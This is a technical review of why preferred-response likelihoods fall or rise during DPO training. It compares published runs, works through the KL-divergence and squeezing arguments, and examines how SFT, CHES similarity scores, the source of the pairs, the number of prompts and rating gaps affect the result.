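Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same settings and the same data, TL;DR summaries, without any further SFT beforehand. Both runs used LoRA, a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch in batches of 16. In the paper's opening figure, which shows log-probabilities on the evaluation set, the preferred and rejected responses both become more likely for Mistral-7B, especially towards the end of training, and less likely for Llama-3-8B.

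The paper contradicts itself about the first of these. Its later discussion of the TL;DR experiments says that both log-probabilities tend to decrease under DPO, and illustrates this with a figure of Mistral-7B runs. The appendix does not resolve the contradiction, because it lists one set of DPO settings for both models and gives no second Mistral-7B configuration that might explain the other result. It also plots DPO for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on TL;DR and UltraFeedback, but does not describe each curve in the text.

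The rise in the opening figure is unlikely to be a labelling error, because the introduction uses it to support one of the paper's two main points, that DPO can make a rejected response more likely, which would be dangerous if that response were unsafe. The later sentence may describe a general tendency or a second run that had the opposite result. The fall in Llama-3-8B is consistent throughout the paper. The result for Mistral-7B is best treated as a rise in at least one run.

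### The reports side by side

The table lists the newest reports first. Numbers are changes in nats since the start of DPO unless marked as rewards, and a dash means the value is missing.

| Source | Starting model | Data | Beta | Learning rate | Length | Measure | Preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Gradient-Gated DPO* | Pythia-410M after SFT | HH-RLHF | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 epochs | log-probability, held-out, with rewordings | −11.90 (−4.84 in an appendix) |
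| *Gradient-Gated DPO* | Qwen1.5-7B after SFT | HH-RLHF | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5–6 epochs | same | −6.24 |
| *Gradient-Gated DPO* | LLaMA-7B after SFT | HH-RLHF | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5–6 epochs | same | −0.06 |
| *Gradient-Gated DPO* | Pythia-410M after SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5–6 epochs | same | −7.33 |
| *Gradient-Gated DPO* | LLaMA-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5–6 epochs | same | +1.13 |
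| *ACPO* | InternVL3-Instruct | in-house image and text pairs | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 epoch | implicit reward | about +2, after a higher peak |
| *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TL;DR | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 epochs | log-probability, training pairs | fell |
| *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-2 Medium | 100 pairs from HH-RLHF | – | – | 1,000 epochs | log-probability | −61.1 |
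| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | TL;DR | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 epoch | log-probability, evaluation set | rose in the opening figure, fell according to the later text |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TL;DR | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 epoch | same | fell |
| Razin and colleagues | Gemma-2B-IT | refusals of unsafe requests | – | – | 1 epoch | log-probability, training pairs | −59.2 |
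| Razin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | refusals of unsafe requests | – | – | 1 epoch | same | −48.1 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 5,000 steps | log-probability | fell |
| Pang and colleagues | the same after SFT on preferred solutions | GSM8K | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 5,000 steps | same | fell further |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-chat | ARC-Challenge and MATH | – | – | – | same | barely rose |
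| Tajwar and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | AlpacaFarm | – | – | – | likelihood | fell |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | – | – | – | likelihood | rose |
| GeneZC, on Zephyr | Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | – | – | – | implicit reward | negative |

The five rows from *Gradient-Gated DPO* share a measure and nearly all their settings, so their values are roughly comparable in size. The largest numbers in the table come from two unusual kinds of run, one with a thousand passes over a tiny dataset and the other with training on refusals, so they are a poor guide to ordinary chat runs. The value of −0.06 is so close to zero that a second run might well have come out slightly positive.

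### Estimating how common the fall is

The share of runs in the table that show a fall can't be used to estimate how often DPO produces one, because most of the runs come from papers that propose a way to prevent the fall. Such a paper needs a baseline in which the fall occurs, since there is nothing to correct in a run where the preferred response's likelihood is already rising.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the effect of plain DPO on preferred-response likelihood varies with the model and dataset. The largest fall the paper states is 11.90 nats, for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, which is also the combination it uses for its detailed comparison with rival methods. That comparison alone would have shown only a fall, but the paper's other tests include one combination with almost no change and one with a rise.

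Citation lists also exaggerate how often the fall appears, because they include papers where somebody saw a fall but leave out the runs in those papers that went the other way. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* cites eleven earlier papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both responses to zero. One is the paper by Pang and colleagues, where the likelihood of the preferred response fell on GSM8K but rose slightly on the other two tasks. *ACPO* could easily be added to such a list, because it uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a run that ended with a net gain.

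Four runs come from sources that weren't promoting a remedy for the fall: the two by Tajwar and colleagues, Zephyr, and the one from the Hugging Face forum whose preferred reward had reached +15. The likelihood of the preferred response fell in two runs and rose in two. Four runs are far too few for an estimate, and the two from users' questions have their own bias because people post logs that puzzle them. Still, the split looks more even than in papers about remedies.

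*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* gives a theoretical reason to expect a fall, though it does not settle how often one occurs. The paper considers an altered training problem that penalizes drift from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. This problem leads to exactly the same DPO loss as the original. If, for a given prompt, some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, every ideal solution to the altered problem gives each response in the dataset at most 1/e of its original probability, a fall of at least one nat in log-likelihood. This condition is very likely to hold when the dataset has only two responses per prompt.

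But the original problem produces the same loss, and its ideal solution allows a good enough response to gain probability. The loss therefore can't determine which of the two solutions training will approach. The argument also concerns ideal solutions, and real training stops long before reaching one. LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, InternVL3 and Tajwar and colleagues' Mistral-7B all gave preferred responses a higher probability after training than before.

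The published runs are also less varied than their number suggests. Most use HH-RLHF, TL;DR or UltraFeedback, and many use Llama or Mistral models. Where the settings are known, beta is nearly always 0.1. A result that recurs across these runs can reflect a peculiarity of the few datasets they share. Companies that use DPO on private data seldom publish their curves, so the runs behind many widely used models are missing.

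On this evidence the fall is common but not universal, though any percentage would be a guess. It occurs in both small and large models, even when the preferred responses are correct solutions that the model wrote itself. The training logs that some developers publish with their models, as Zephyr's did, could give a fairer estimate, because most of those developers were trying to make a useful model and had no stake in whether the likelihood of preferred responses rose or fell. Anyone collecting these logs would have to include every DPO model that met a fixed rule, such as being uploaded in a given month, and record the reference model and beta along with the final reward.

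## The starting model and earlier supervised fine-tuning

Before DPO, developers often run SFT on the preferred responses from the same dataset, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended in 2023. This makes the model more likely to write those responses before DPO begins. *From r to Q* argues that their likelihood should then be expected to fall during DPO, and compares a run that included SFT with one that didn't.

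### DPO with and without SFT

Both runs trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on the TL;DR summaries, using the default settings of the original public DPO code. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected summaries both declined during DPO while the margin between them grew, so the preferred summaries became less likely. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero, so they became more likely.

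The paper found a similar contrast with contrastive preference learning, a relative of DPO for sequential decisions. On a task where a robot picks objects out of a bin, implicit rewards decreased after SFT and increased without it.

The two Pythia runs measure change from different starting points, because the reference model is the SFT model in one and the original pretrained model in the other. A summary whose log-likelihood rises by 20 nats in SFT and falls by 5 in DPO still ends up more likely than it would after a rise of 5 nats in DPO alone. Part of the rise without SFT may also come from the model learning what a TL;DR summary looks like, which it would otherwise have learned in SFT.

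### The argument that likelihoods should fall

The argument in *From r to Q* relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions p and q over possible responses y, it is

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The sum is an average over responses drawn from p, so swapping p and q generally changes the result.

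The argument starts with an identity. If one draws many responses from the reference model and averages their implicit rewards, the result is

average of β · ln( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = −β · D_KL(π_ref‖π_θ)

The left side is the definition of the divergence with the fraction inverted, which gives the minus sign. This holds at every point in training, for any loss.

At the start of DPO, the model being trained and the reference model are the same, so the divergence between them is zero. Once training changes the model's probabilities, the divergence is positive, so the average implicit reward is negative. Responses drawn from the reference model therefore lose log-probability on average, as they would under any training that changes the model.

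So far the argument covers only responses sampled from the reference model. *From r to Q* acknowledges that this doesn't force the log-probability of the preferred responses to fall. To extend the argument to them, it assumes that SFT on the preferred responses alone makes the reference model's distribution match theirs. Averaging over the preferred responses is then the same as averaging over the reference model's own, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses must fall too.

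The identity is correct, so the argument depends on this last assumption. A prompt with only three possible responses shows how much the assumption matters.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio | Reference probability × log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.34 | +0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to about −0.16, negative as the identity requires, even though A has become more likely. If A is the preferred response in 80 percent of pairs and B and C in 10 percent each, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is +0.16. The average is −0.16 when the preferred responses occur in the reference model's proportions of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

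When the SFT model's probabilities match each response's share of the preferred responses, any change to those probabilities lowers the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. Suppose responses A, B and C make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the preferred responses, and SFT has given them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If DPO then moves the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.04 nats, even though A, the most common response, becomes more likely.

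The same algebra also covers starting models that match only partly. With p⁺ for the distribution of preferred responses,

average change in their log-probability = D_KL(p⁺‖π_ref) − D_KL(p⁺‖π_θ)

The average log-likelihood of the preferred responses rises if DPO brings the model closer to their distribution and falls if it moves the model further away. It can rise by at most the distance that remains after SFT. SFT on the preferred responses is meant to shrink this distance, which leaves less room for a rise. This fits the two Pythia runs and the steeper fall that Pang and colleagues saw after SFT on the same preferred solutions. Even when there is room for a rise, DPO may not produce one.

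*From r to Q* describes the fall as expected, but warns that DPO after this kind of SFT makes all the data less likely in favour of responses outside the dataset, which could cause overfitting. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, calls the fall in both responses' likelihoods a harmful tendency, and gives the example of a pair whose responses are both good, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

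### Whether real starting models meet the condition

Tajwar and colleagues object that a reference model's distribution usually differs from that of the preferred responses. The reference model typically generates both responses in each pair, so the preferred ones are its better outputs, not a representative sample. In their view, it is unclear whether the model would match the distribution of the preferred responses even after SFT on those responses alone.

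The starting model almost certainly doesn't match the distribution of preferred responses in the training pairs. If a dataset has one preferred response per prompt, its empirical distribution gives that exact text a probability of one, so a model that matched it would give the text a log-probability of zero. The 200-token response in the earlier example had a log-probability of −100 nats, so it could in principle gain 100. A match is more plausible for the wider population of responses that labellers would have preferred, and so for held-out pairs, but it is hard to check because that population is known only through samples.

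The identity is still useful when both responses come from the reference model. Preferred and rejected responses taken together are then ordinary draws from that model, so the mean of their two average rewards must be −β · D_KL(π_ref‖π_θ). If the average margin is m, the preferred responses' average reward is

m/2 − β · D_KL(π_ref‖π_θ)

With a margin of 3 and a beta of 0.1, the preferred responses gain probability if the divergence is below 15 nats and lose it if the divergence is higher. This applies to fresh pairs, since a model can memorise the ones it trained on. Tajwar and colleagues built their AlpacaFarm pairs this way, using two responses per prompt from Pythia-1.4B and a reward model to label them, and tracked likelihoods on held-out data. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell in that run, so by this formula the divergence from the reference model was too large for the margin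 to offset.

They also object that the preferred response often becomes less likely even though the condition isn't met, so something other than a perfect match between the reference model and the preferred responses must explain the fall. They suggest the amount of data, the similarity of the two responses and the capacity of the model. In a small synthetic problem, they sampled both responses from the reference model and trained with IPO, a close relative of DPO. The preferred responses became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many. The kind of starting model was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

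Other researchers' runs also show that the likelihood of preferred responses can fall without SFT on those responses. Razin and colleagues saw it fall without SFT in their one-word experiments, and Yuan and colleagues' Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less likely to write the preferred TL;DR summaries even though it had not first been fine-tuned on them. SFT does not guarantee a fall either. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, LLaMA-7B had gone through SFT, and the log-likelihood of the preferred responses on UltraFeedback still rose by 1.13 nats.

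The likelihood of preferred responses should have more room to rise after SFT on other material than after SFT on those same responses. It rose in Tajwar and colleagues' UltraFeedback run, where the Mistral-7B model had first gone through SFT on part of UltraChat, a separate collection of conversations with responses by GPT-3.5. However, Zephyr's preferred rewards were negative in what was reportedly the same setup, which weakens this explanation. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the rise in their own run mainly to large differences between the two responses in each pair.

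### Longer and gentler SFT

One experiment on HH-RLHF tested this more directly by changing only the amount of SFT. A model received zero, one or ten epochs of SFT on the preferred responses, followed by DPO, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in both stages. Log-probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one. Even with no SFT, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose only briefly before falling, unlike in the TL;DR run, where their reward stayed above zero.

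The faster fall after longer SFT has two possible explanations. One is that ten epochs of SFT give the preferred responses a higher starting likelihood, so they have less room to rise and further to drop. The other is the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an improbable response moves probability towards whatever output was already most likely. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why most responses lose likelihood much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate. The effect is stronger when the rejected response already has a low probability, and DPO keeps lowering that probability during training.

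A choice among three tokens is enough to reproduce squeezing. A language model gives each token a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. In the simplest version, a training step that pushes one token down raises every token's score in proportion to its current probability, and also subtracts a fixed amount from the target's score. With a step size of 1, a push on the third token has these results:

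| Starting probabilities | After pushing the third token down |
| --- | --- |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.35, 0.13 |
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.68, 0.31, 0.01 |

In the first row, both of the other tokens gain probability. In the second, the target had little probability to lose, and the middle token loses some too, although nothing lowered it directly. Long SFT on the preferred responses makes the model's predictions more peaked, and so closer to the second row.

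The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred response. At the token where the two responses first differ, this push and the downward push on the rejected response together make the preferred token more likely, as in Yuan and colleagues' simplified model. Squeezing can therefore lower the preferred response's likelihood only at later tokens, where the model predicts the two responses from different contexts.

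Lowering the learning rate can also limit how much SFT changes the model. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reduced it from the commonly used 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the base version of Llama 3 and to 10⁻⁶ for Mistral, and kept the DPO settings the same. The SFT models improved moderately, and the models after DPO improved significantly. The paper argues that SFT needs smaller steps because nothing else restrains how far it moves the model. In its theory, SFT includes a term involving the reference model, but this term doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it has no effect on their gradient.

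Gentler SFT would probably leave the likelihood of preferred responses more room to rise during DPO. But better performance is not evidence that it rose, since Pang and colleagues' model became more accurate at mathematics while its preferred solutions became less likely.

### SFT on both responses

Running SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO can test the squeezing explanation. This raises the likelihood of the preferred responses about as much as SFT on them alone, but it also makes the rejected responses more likely when DPO begins. If squeezing is the main cause of the fall, the likelihood of the preferred responses should then drop less during DPO.

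*Gradient-Gated DPO* tried this method, called extended SFT, with Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. The table gives changes in nats from each SFT model to the model after DPO.

| Quantity | Ordinary SFT, then DPO | Extended SFT, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred responses | −11.90 | −12.20 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | −23.26 |
| Unrelated text | −27.55 | −20.27 |
| Gap between preferred and rejected | +14.45 | +8.86 |

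The log-likelihood of unrelated text fell about 7 nats less after extended SFT, as expected if squeezing had weakened, but that of the preferred responses fell just as much as without it. The 0.3-nat difference between the two methods means little, because the paper's two figures for plain DPO on this model differ by 7 nats.

After extended SFT, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell by about 1.4 nats for each nat that the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened, compared with 0.8 after ordinary SFT. The figures for extended SFT aren't entirely consistent, since the changes in the preferred and rejected responses imply a gap of 11.06 nats instead of 8.86. With the larger gap, the drop is still 1.1 nats per nat.

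In the paper's three other models, the log-likelihood of rejected responses also fell less, or rose slightly, when DPO followed extended SFT. The change went from −30.47 to −22.60 nats in Qwen-0.5B, from −10.45 to −9.35 in Qwen1.5-7B and from −0.88 to +0.15 in LLaMA-7B. The Pythia-410M result is a reason not to assume the same of preferred responses.

Extended SFT may still improve the model's answers. In a separate comparison, one model had two epochs of ordinary SFT and another had two epochs of extended SFT, and both then had the same DPO training. Before DPO, ChatGPT, acting as a judge, chose the extended model's answers 47 percent of the time. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose them 69 percent of the time and Claude, a second judge, 60 percent. After six epochs, these figures fell to 67 and 54 percent.

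## How the choice of preference pairs changes the result

Training the same model on different preference pairs can make it more or less likely to write the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues found both results within a single dataset after sorting its pairs by how similarly the model represents the two responses in each.

### A similarity score for pairs

Before predicting each token, a language model converts the prompt and all earlier tokens into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Write H⁺ for the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred response, and H⁻ for the same sum in the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

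CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻, the summed hidden embeddings of the preferred and dispreferred responses, minus the squared norm of H⁺. Real hidden embeddings have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If H⁺ were (3, 1) and H⁻ were (3, 2), the score would be 11 − 10 = 1. If H⁻ were (1, −2) instead, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

The formula resembles the condition for a fall in a single training step, g⁺·g⁻ > ‖g⁺‖², with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues derived it by treating the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change directly. In the full expression, each product of two embeddings has a weight between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's token predictions. These weights were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to one. They also left out a part that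 depends on the tokens themselves. Because of these simplifications, the score is better for ranking pairs than for predicting whether a particular response's likelihood will rise or fall. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset, but the scores apply only to the model that produced the embeddings.

### Training on high-scoring and low-scoring pairs

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human-labelled pairs from AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, with the lowest scores, scores around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset and measured the change in the mean log-probability of that subset's preferred responses, averaged over three runs. The models were OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each run was short, at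 16 steps (one epoch in batches of 32), and used a low learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and a beta of 0.1.

On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of preferred responses fell severely in the highest-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Without exception, subsets with higher scores had larger falls or smaller rises. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, with IPO instead of DPO, and at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷.

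Two other measures of similarity did not predict the falls. One was normalised edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Arka Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause the fall. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. When Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs into subsets by either measure, the preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset, and the few falls were minor.

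Neither measure tracked the falls, so subsets sorted by them should contain a fairly ordinary mix of high-scoring and low-scoring pairs. Preferred responses became more likely with these subsets, which suggests that training on a typical sample of these datasets has the same effect, at least over 16 small steps. Longer training could reverse this.

The experiment also included separate training on each group of pairs. Training on high-scoring pairs clearly lowered the likelihood of their own preferred responses, but the experiment did not measure how much these pairs would affect other pairs in a mixed dataset, or how much removing them would help.

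### Response length

High-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response, while low-scoring pairs often have a longer preferred response. Razin and colleagues give examples for Llama-3-8B. One of the highest-scoring pairs contains two solutions to a word problem about birdhouses, with 210 tokens in the preferred solution and 425 in the rejected one. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected response is 16 tokens long and consists of a heading and a statement of confidence.

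The formula makes the score likely to depend on response length. More than 99 percent of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings for different UltraFeedback responses are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same unit vector, length alone would determine the ranking. A pair with a 200-token preferred response and a 300-token rejected one would score 200 × 300 − 200² = 20,000, and swapping the two responses would give 300 × 200 − 300² = −30,000.

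Dividing each sum by its number of tokens removes this effect, so both pairs in the example would score zero. Razin and colleagues define a length-normalised CHES score this way but use it only in their refusal experiments. The subsets from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm therefore differ in length as well as similarity.

Unlike the other two measures, CHES adds up embeddings over a whole response, so some of its advantage may come from response length. Razin and colleagues did not try sorting the pairs by difference in length alone. If that worked as well as CHES, developers could find the pairs most likely to lower the preferred response's likelihood by counting tokens.

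The length of the rejected response could affect whether the preferred response's likelihood rises or falls, because a longer response has more terms in its gradient, g⁻. If those terms align with the preferred response's gradient, g⁺, then g⁺·g⁻ grows while ‖g⁺‖² stays the same.

The two responses in the bisque pair also differ in quality, since the rejected one contains no recipe. A model might learn from such a pair that complete answers are better, that long answers are better, or both.

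### Responses from the same model or from others

The refusal experiments give the clearest contrast between two sources of pairs. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred and used a separate reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals.

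They also built a "gold" dataset for the same prompts, using human-labelled responses from various other models. Every gold pair had a refusal as the preferred response and a compliant answer as the rejected one.

The table gives the mean change in the log-probability of the preferred responses, in nats, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Training pairs | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
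| --- | --- | --- |
| All on-policy pairs | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 |
| The 5 percent of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 |

The difference between on-policy and gold pairs is far larger than the variation between runs. Under IPO, the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 73.4 and 65.9 nats for the two models with on-policy pairs, and rose by 27.4 and 26.2 nats with gold pairs.

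The two experiments differed in learning rate as well as in the source of the responses. Razin and colleagues tried several learning rates for each dataset and used the largest that trained stably, which was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the on-policy pairs and 10⁻⁶ for the gold pairs. To a first approximation, the learning rate changes the size of a step's effect but not its direction, so it probably doesn't explain the change of sign. It could explain some of the difference in size, and the approximation may fail over about a dozen steps.

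The gold pairs also contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, whereas most of the on-policy pairs do not. In one on-policy pair, both responses were refusals by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, and both ended with the same offer of other help. Pairs of two refusals tended to have high length-normalised CHES scores, as did pairs of two compliant answers. Training on either type alone lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses.

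The middle row of the table helps to separate the effect of contrast between the two responses from the effect of their source. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores, so the filtered set of about 18 pairs should consist largely of these. The likelihood of its preferred responses still fell, though by less than in the full set, so a clear contrast was probably not enough to produce the rise on the gold pairs. Training on the filtered set also raised the models' refusal rates, while training on the full on-policy set lowered them. A large fall in the likelihood of preferred refusals therefore did not always make the models less safe.

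The preferred response's starting likelihood may explain more of the difference. If a model already gives one stock refusal a third of the time, that refusal has a log-probability of about −1.1 and can gain at most 1.1 nats. A refusal in another model's wording starts much lower, so it can rise further. Some of the likelihood gain on the gold pairs may therefore come from learning how other models phrase their refusals.

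The two full-scale runs by Tajwar and colleagues fit the same pattern, although they also used different models and different SFT. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell when Pythia-1.4B was trained on pairs it had generated, and rose in the run on UltraFeedback, where the responses came from other models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

The likelihood of preferred responses can fall even when the model being trained didn't write the responses in the preference pairs. This happened with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries and with Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF.

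Developers can also pair fixed preferred responses from a stronger source with rejected responses that the current model writes as it trains. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that this is close to SFT on the preferred responses when beta is small. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one. If y stands for any response and g_y for the gradient of its log-probability, then

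Σ π_θ(y|x) · g_y = 0

The left side is the average gradient over responses drawn from the current model. When the rejected responses are drawn this way and all pairs have about the same weight, their downward pushes cancel on average. This leaves the upward push on the preferred responses and a small pull towards the reference model, so the preferred responses should become more likely, as in SFT.

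The cancellation does not apply to ordinary on-policy pairs, because a labeller has picked the worse of two responses, so the rejected responses are not random draws. It also weakens if the developer generates the rejected responses once and reuses them as the model changes.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction with benchmark scores. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length, SFT scored 18.7 and this form of DPO scored 19.0 with one dataset. With another dataset, SFT scored 35.8 and DPO scored 37.6. The similar scores are consistent with the theory, but a direct test would compare the likelihoods of the preferred responses.

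The effect of on-policy pairs on performance also varies by model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy pairs were about three times as effective as pairs from a fixed dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. This comparison measured how well the models met human preferences, not whether the likelihood of the preferred responses rose or fell.

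### The number of prompts

Training on more prompts can make the likelihood of preferred responses fall instead of rise, as it did in a synthetic experiment by Tajwar and colleagues. They attribute the change to the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. With a small enough dataset, the model can raise the likelihood of each preferred response separately. Because the problem was artificial, we can infer little about real language models from the number of prompts at which the direction changed.

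In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) looked at a single training step in a language model. They had GPT-4o write a preferred and a rejected response to each of 64 prompts. They also prepared a paraphrase of each preferred response and an unrelated response to the same prompt.

In one experiment, a model was trained for one step on each of 64 preference pairs separately, starting from the same model every time. The preferred response became more likely, as did a paraphrase that was not in the training data. The rejected response became less likely, and the likelihood of an unrelated response hardly changed. When the model was instead trained for one step on all 64 pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

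In Kim and colleagues' theory, a first step should raise the likelihood of every response that always wins its comparisons. The theory assumes that a step on one response doesn't affect the others, but the rise in the paraphrases' likelihood shows that it does in real models. Kim and colleagues call this effect semantic spillover and suggest that it causes some of the falls in larger datasets.

The first-order approximation for a single pair can be extended to include spillover. For a batch of N pairs, the preferred response in pair i changes by

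change in ln π_θ(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) ≈ (η · β/N) · Σⱼ σ(−mⱼ) · gᵢ⁺·(gⱼ⁺ − gⱼ⁻)

The sum runs over every pair j in the batch. The term where j equals i is the pair's effect on its own preferred response, and the other terms are the effects of other pairs on that response. Suppose, leaving out the constants, that a pair's own term is +3 and the other 63 terms average −0.1. The total is 3 − 6.3 = −3.3, so the preferred response's likelihood falls even though its own pair increases it.

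Other pairs can also raise the likelihood of a preferred response, and under the formula their total effect need not be negative. Razin and colleagues show that this likelihood falls when the added pairs include the same text as the rejected response to other prompts, and that pairs with quite different responses can lower it too. Refusal data may contain many conflicts of the first kind, because a model can give nearly the same refusal to dozens of requests, and a labeller or reward model might prefer it for one prompt and reject it for another.

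Kim and colleagues' experiment may also have changed the step size. Their formula adds the gradients of all 64 pairs, but their description refers to averaging them. If they added the gradients and kept the same learning rate, the batch step could have been much larger than the single-pair steps. Some of the falls might then come from too large a step rather than from spillover. Repeating the batch step at one sixty-fourth of the learning rate would test this.

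The likelihood of preferred responses can fall even when training uses few prompts. It fell for GPT-2 Medium trained on only 100 pairs, though over 1,000 epochs, and Razin and colleagues saw it drop during training on a single prompt.

### Rating gaps

Datasets such as UltraFeedback give each response a quality score, and developers often remove pairs whose scores are close. A common reason is the belief that training on these pairs makes preferred responses less likely. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores less than one point apart.

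Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different rating gaps. With smaller gaps, the loss fell more slowly, the model ranked fewer pairs correctly, the reward margins were smaller, and the finished models did worse on AlpacaEval 2. None of these measurements shows whether the likelihood of the preferred response rose or fell. The paper links small gaps to likelihood displacement by citing earlier work, including that of Razin and colleagues, who measured the similarity between paired responses rather than their rating gaps.

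A small rating gap is a poor sign that two responses are similar. Pang, Zhu and colleagues found that pairs with closer ratings tended to be further apart according to a separate embedding model. They suspect the embedding model is at fault, but two good answers can also take quite different approaches. The CHES results therefore don't justify removing pairs with close ratings.

In the same paper, removing high-CHES pairs did not improve general chat performance. Plain DPO on UltraFeedback had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.37 percent on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate fell to 8.13 percent when filtering by CHES kept 90 percent of the pairs, and to 6.16 percent when it kept half. Each model trained for one epoch, so the filtered runs had fewer training steps, which may have contributed to the lower scores.

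### Properties that varied alone

Pan and colleagues separated quality from rating gap more carefully. In some comparisons they changed only the rejected responses, which altered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. They reported benchmark scores for these runs, but the same design could show how each change affects likelihood. The experiments that did track likelihood mostly changed several properties at once.

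| Property of interest | Comparison | Other differences | Preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHES score | five subsets of 512 pairs, by Razin and colleagues | response length, and possibly the gap in quality | fell with high scores, rose with low ones |
| Source of the responses | on-policy and gold refusals, by Razin and colleagues | learning rate and the share of pairs with two refusals | fell on on-policy pairs, rose on gold ones |
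| Difference between the responses | AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, by Tajwar and colleagues | model, SFT and source of the responses | fell on AlpacaFarm, rose on UltraFeedback |
| Number of prompts | synthetic problem, by Tajwar and colleagues | none reported | rose with few, fell with many |
| Number of pairs in one step | 1 and 64 pairs, by Kim and colleagues | possibly the size of the step | rose with 1, often fell with 64 |

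## Beta, learning rate and length of training

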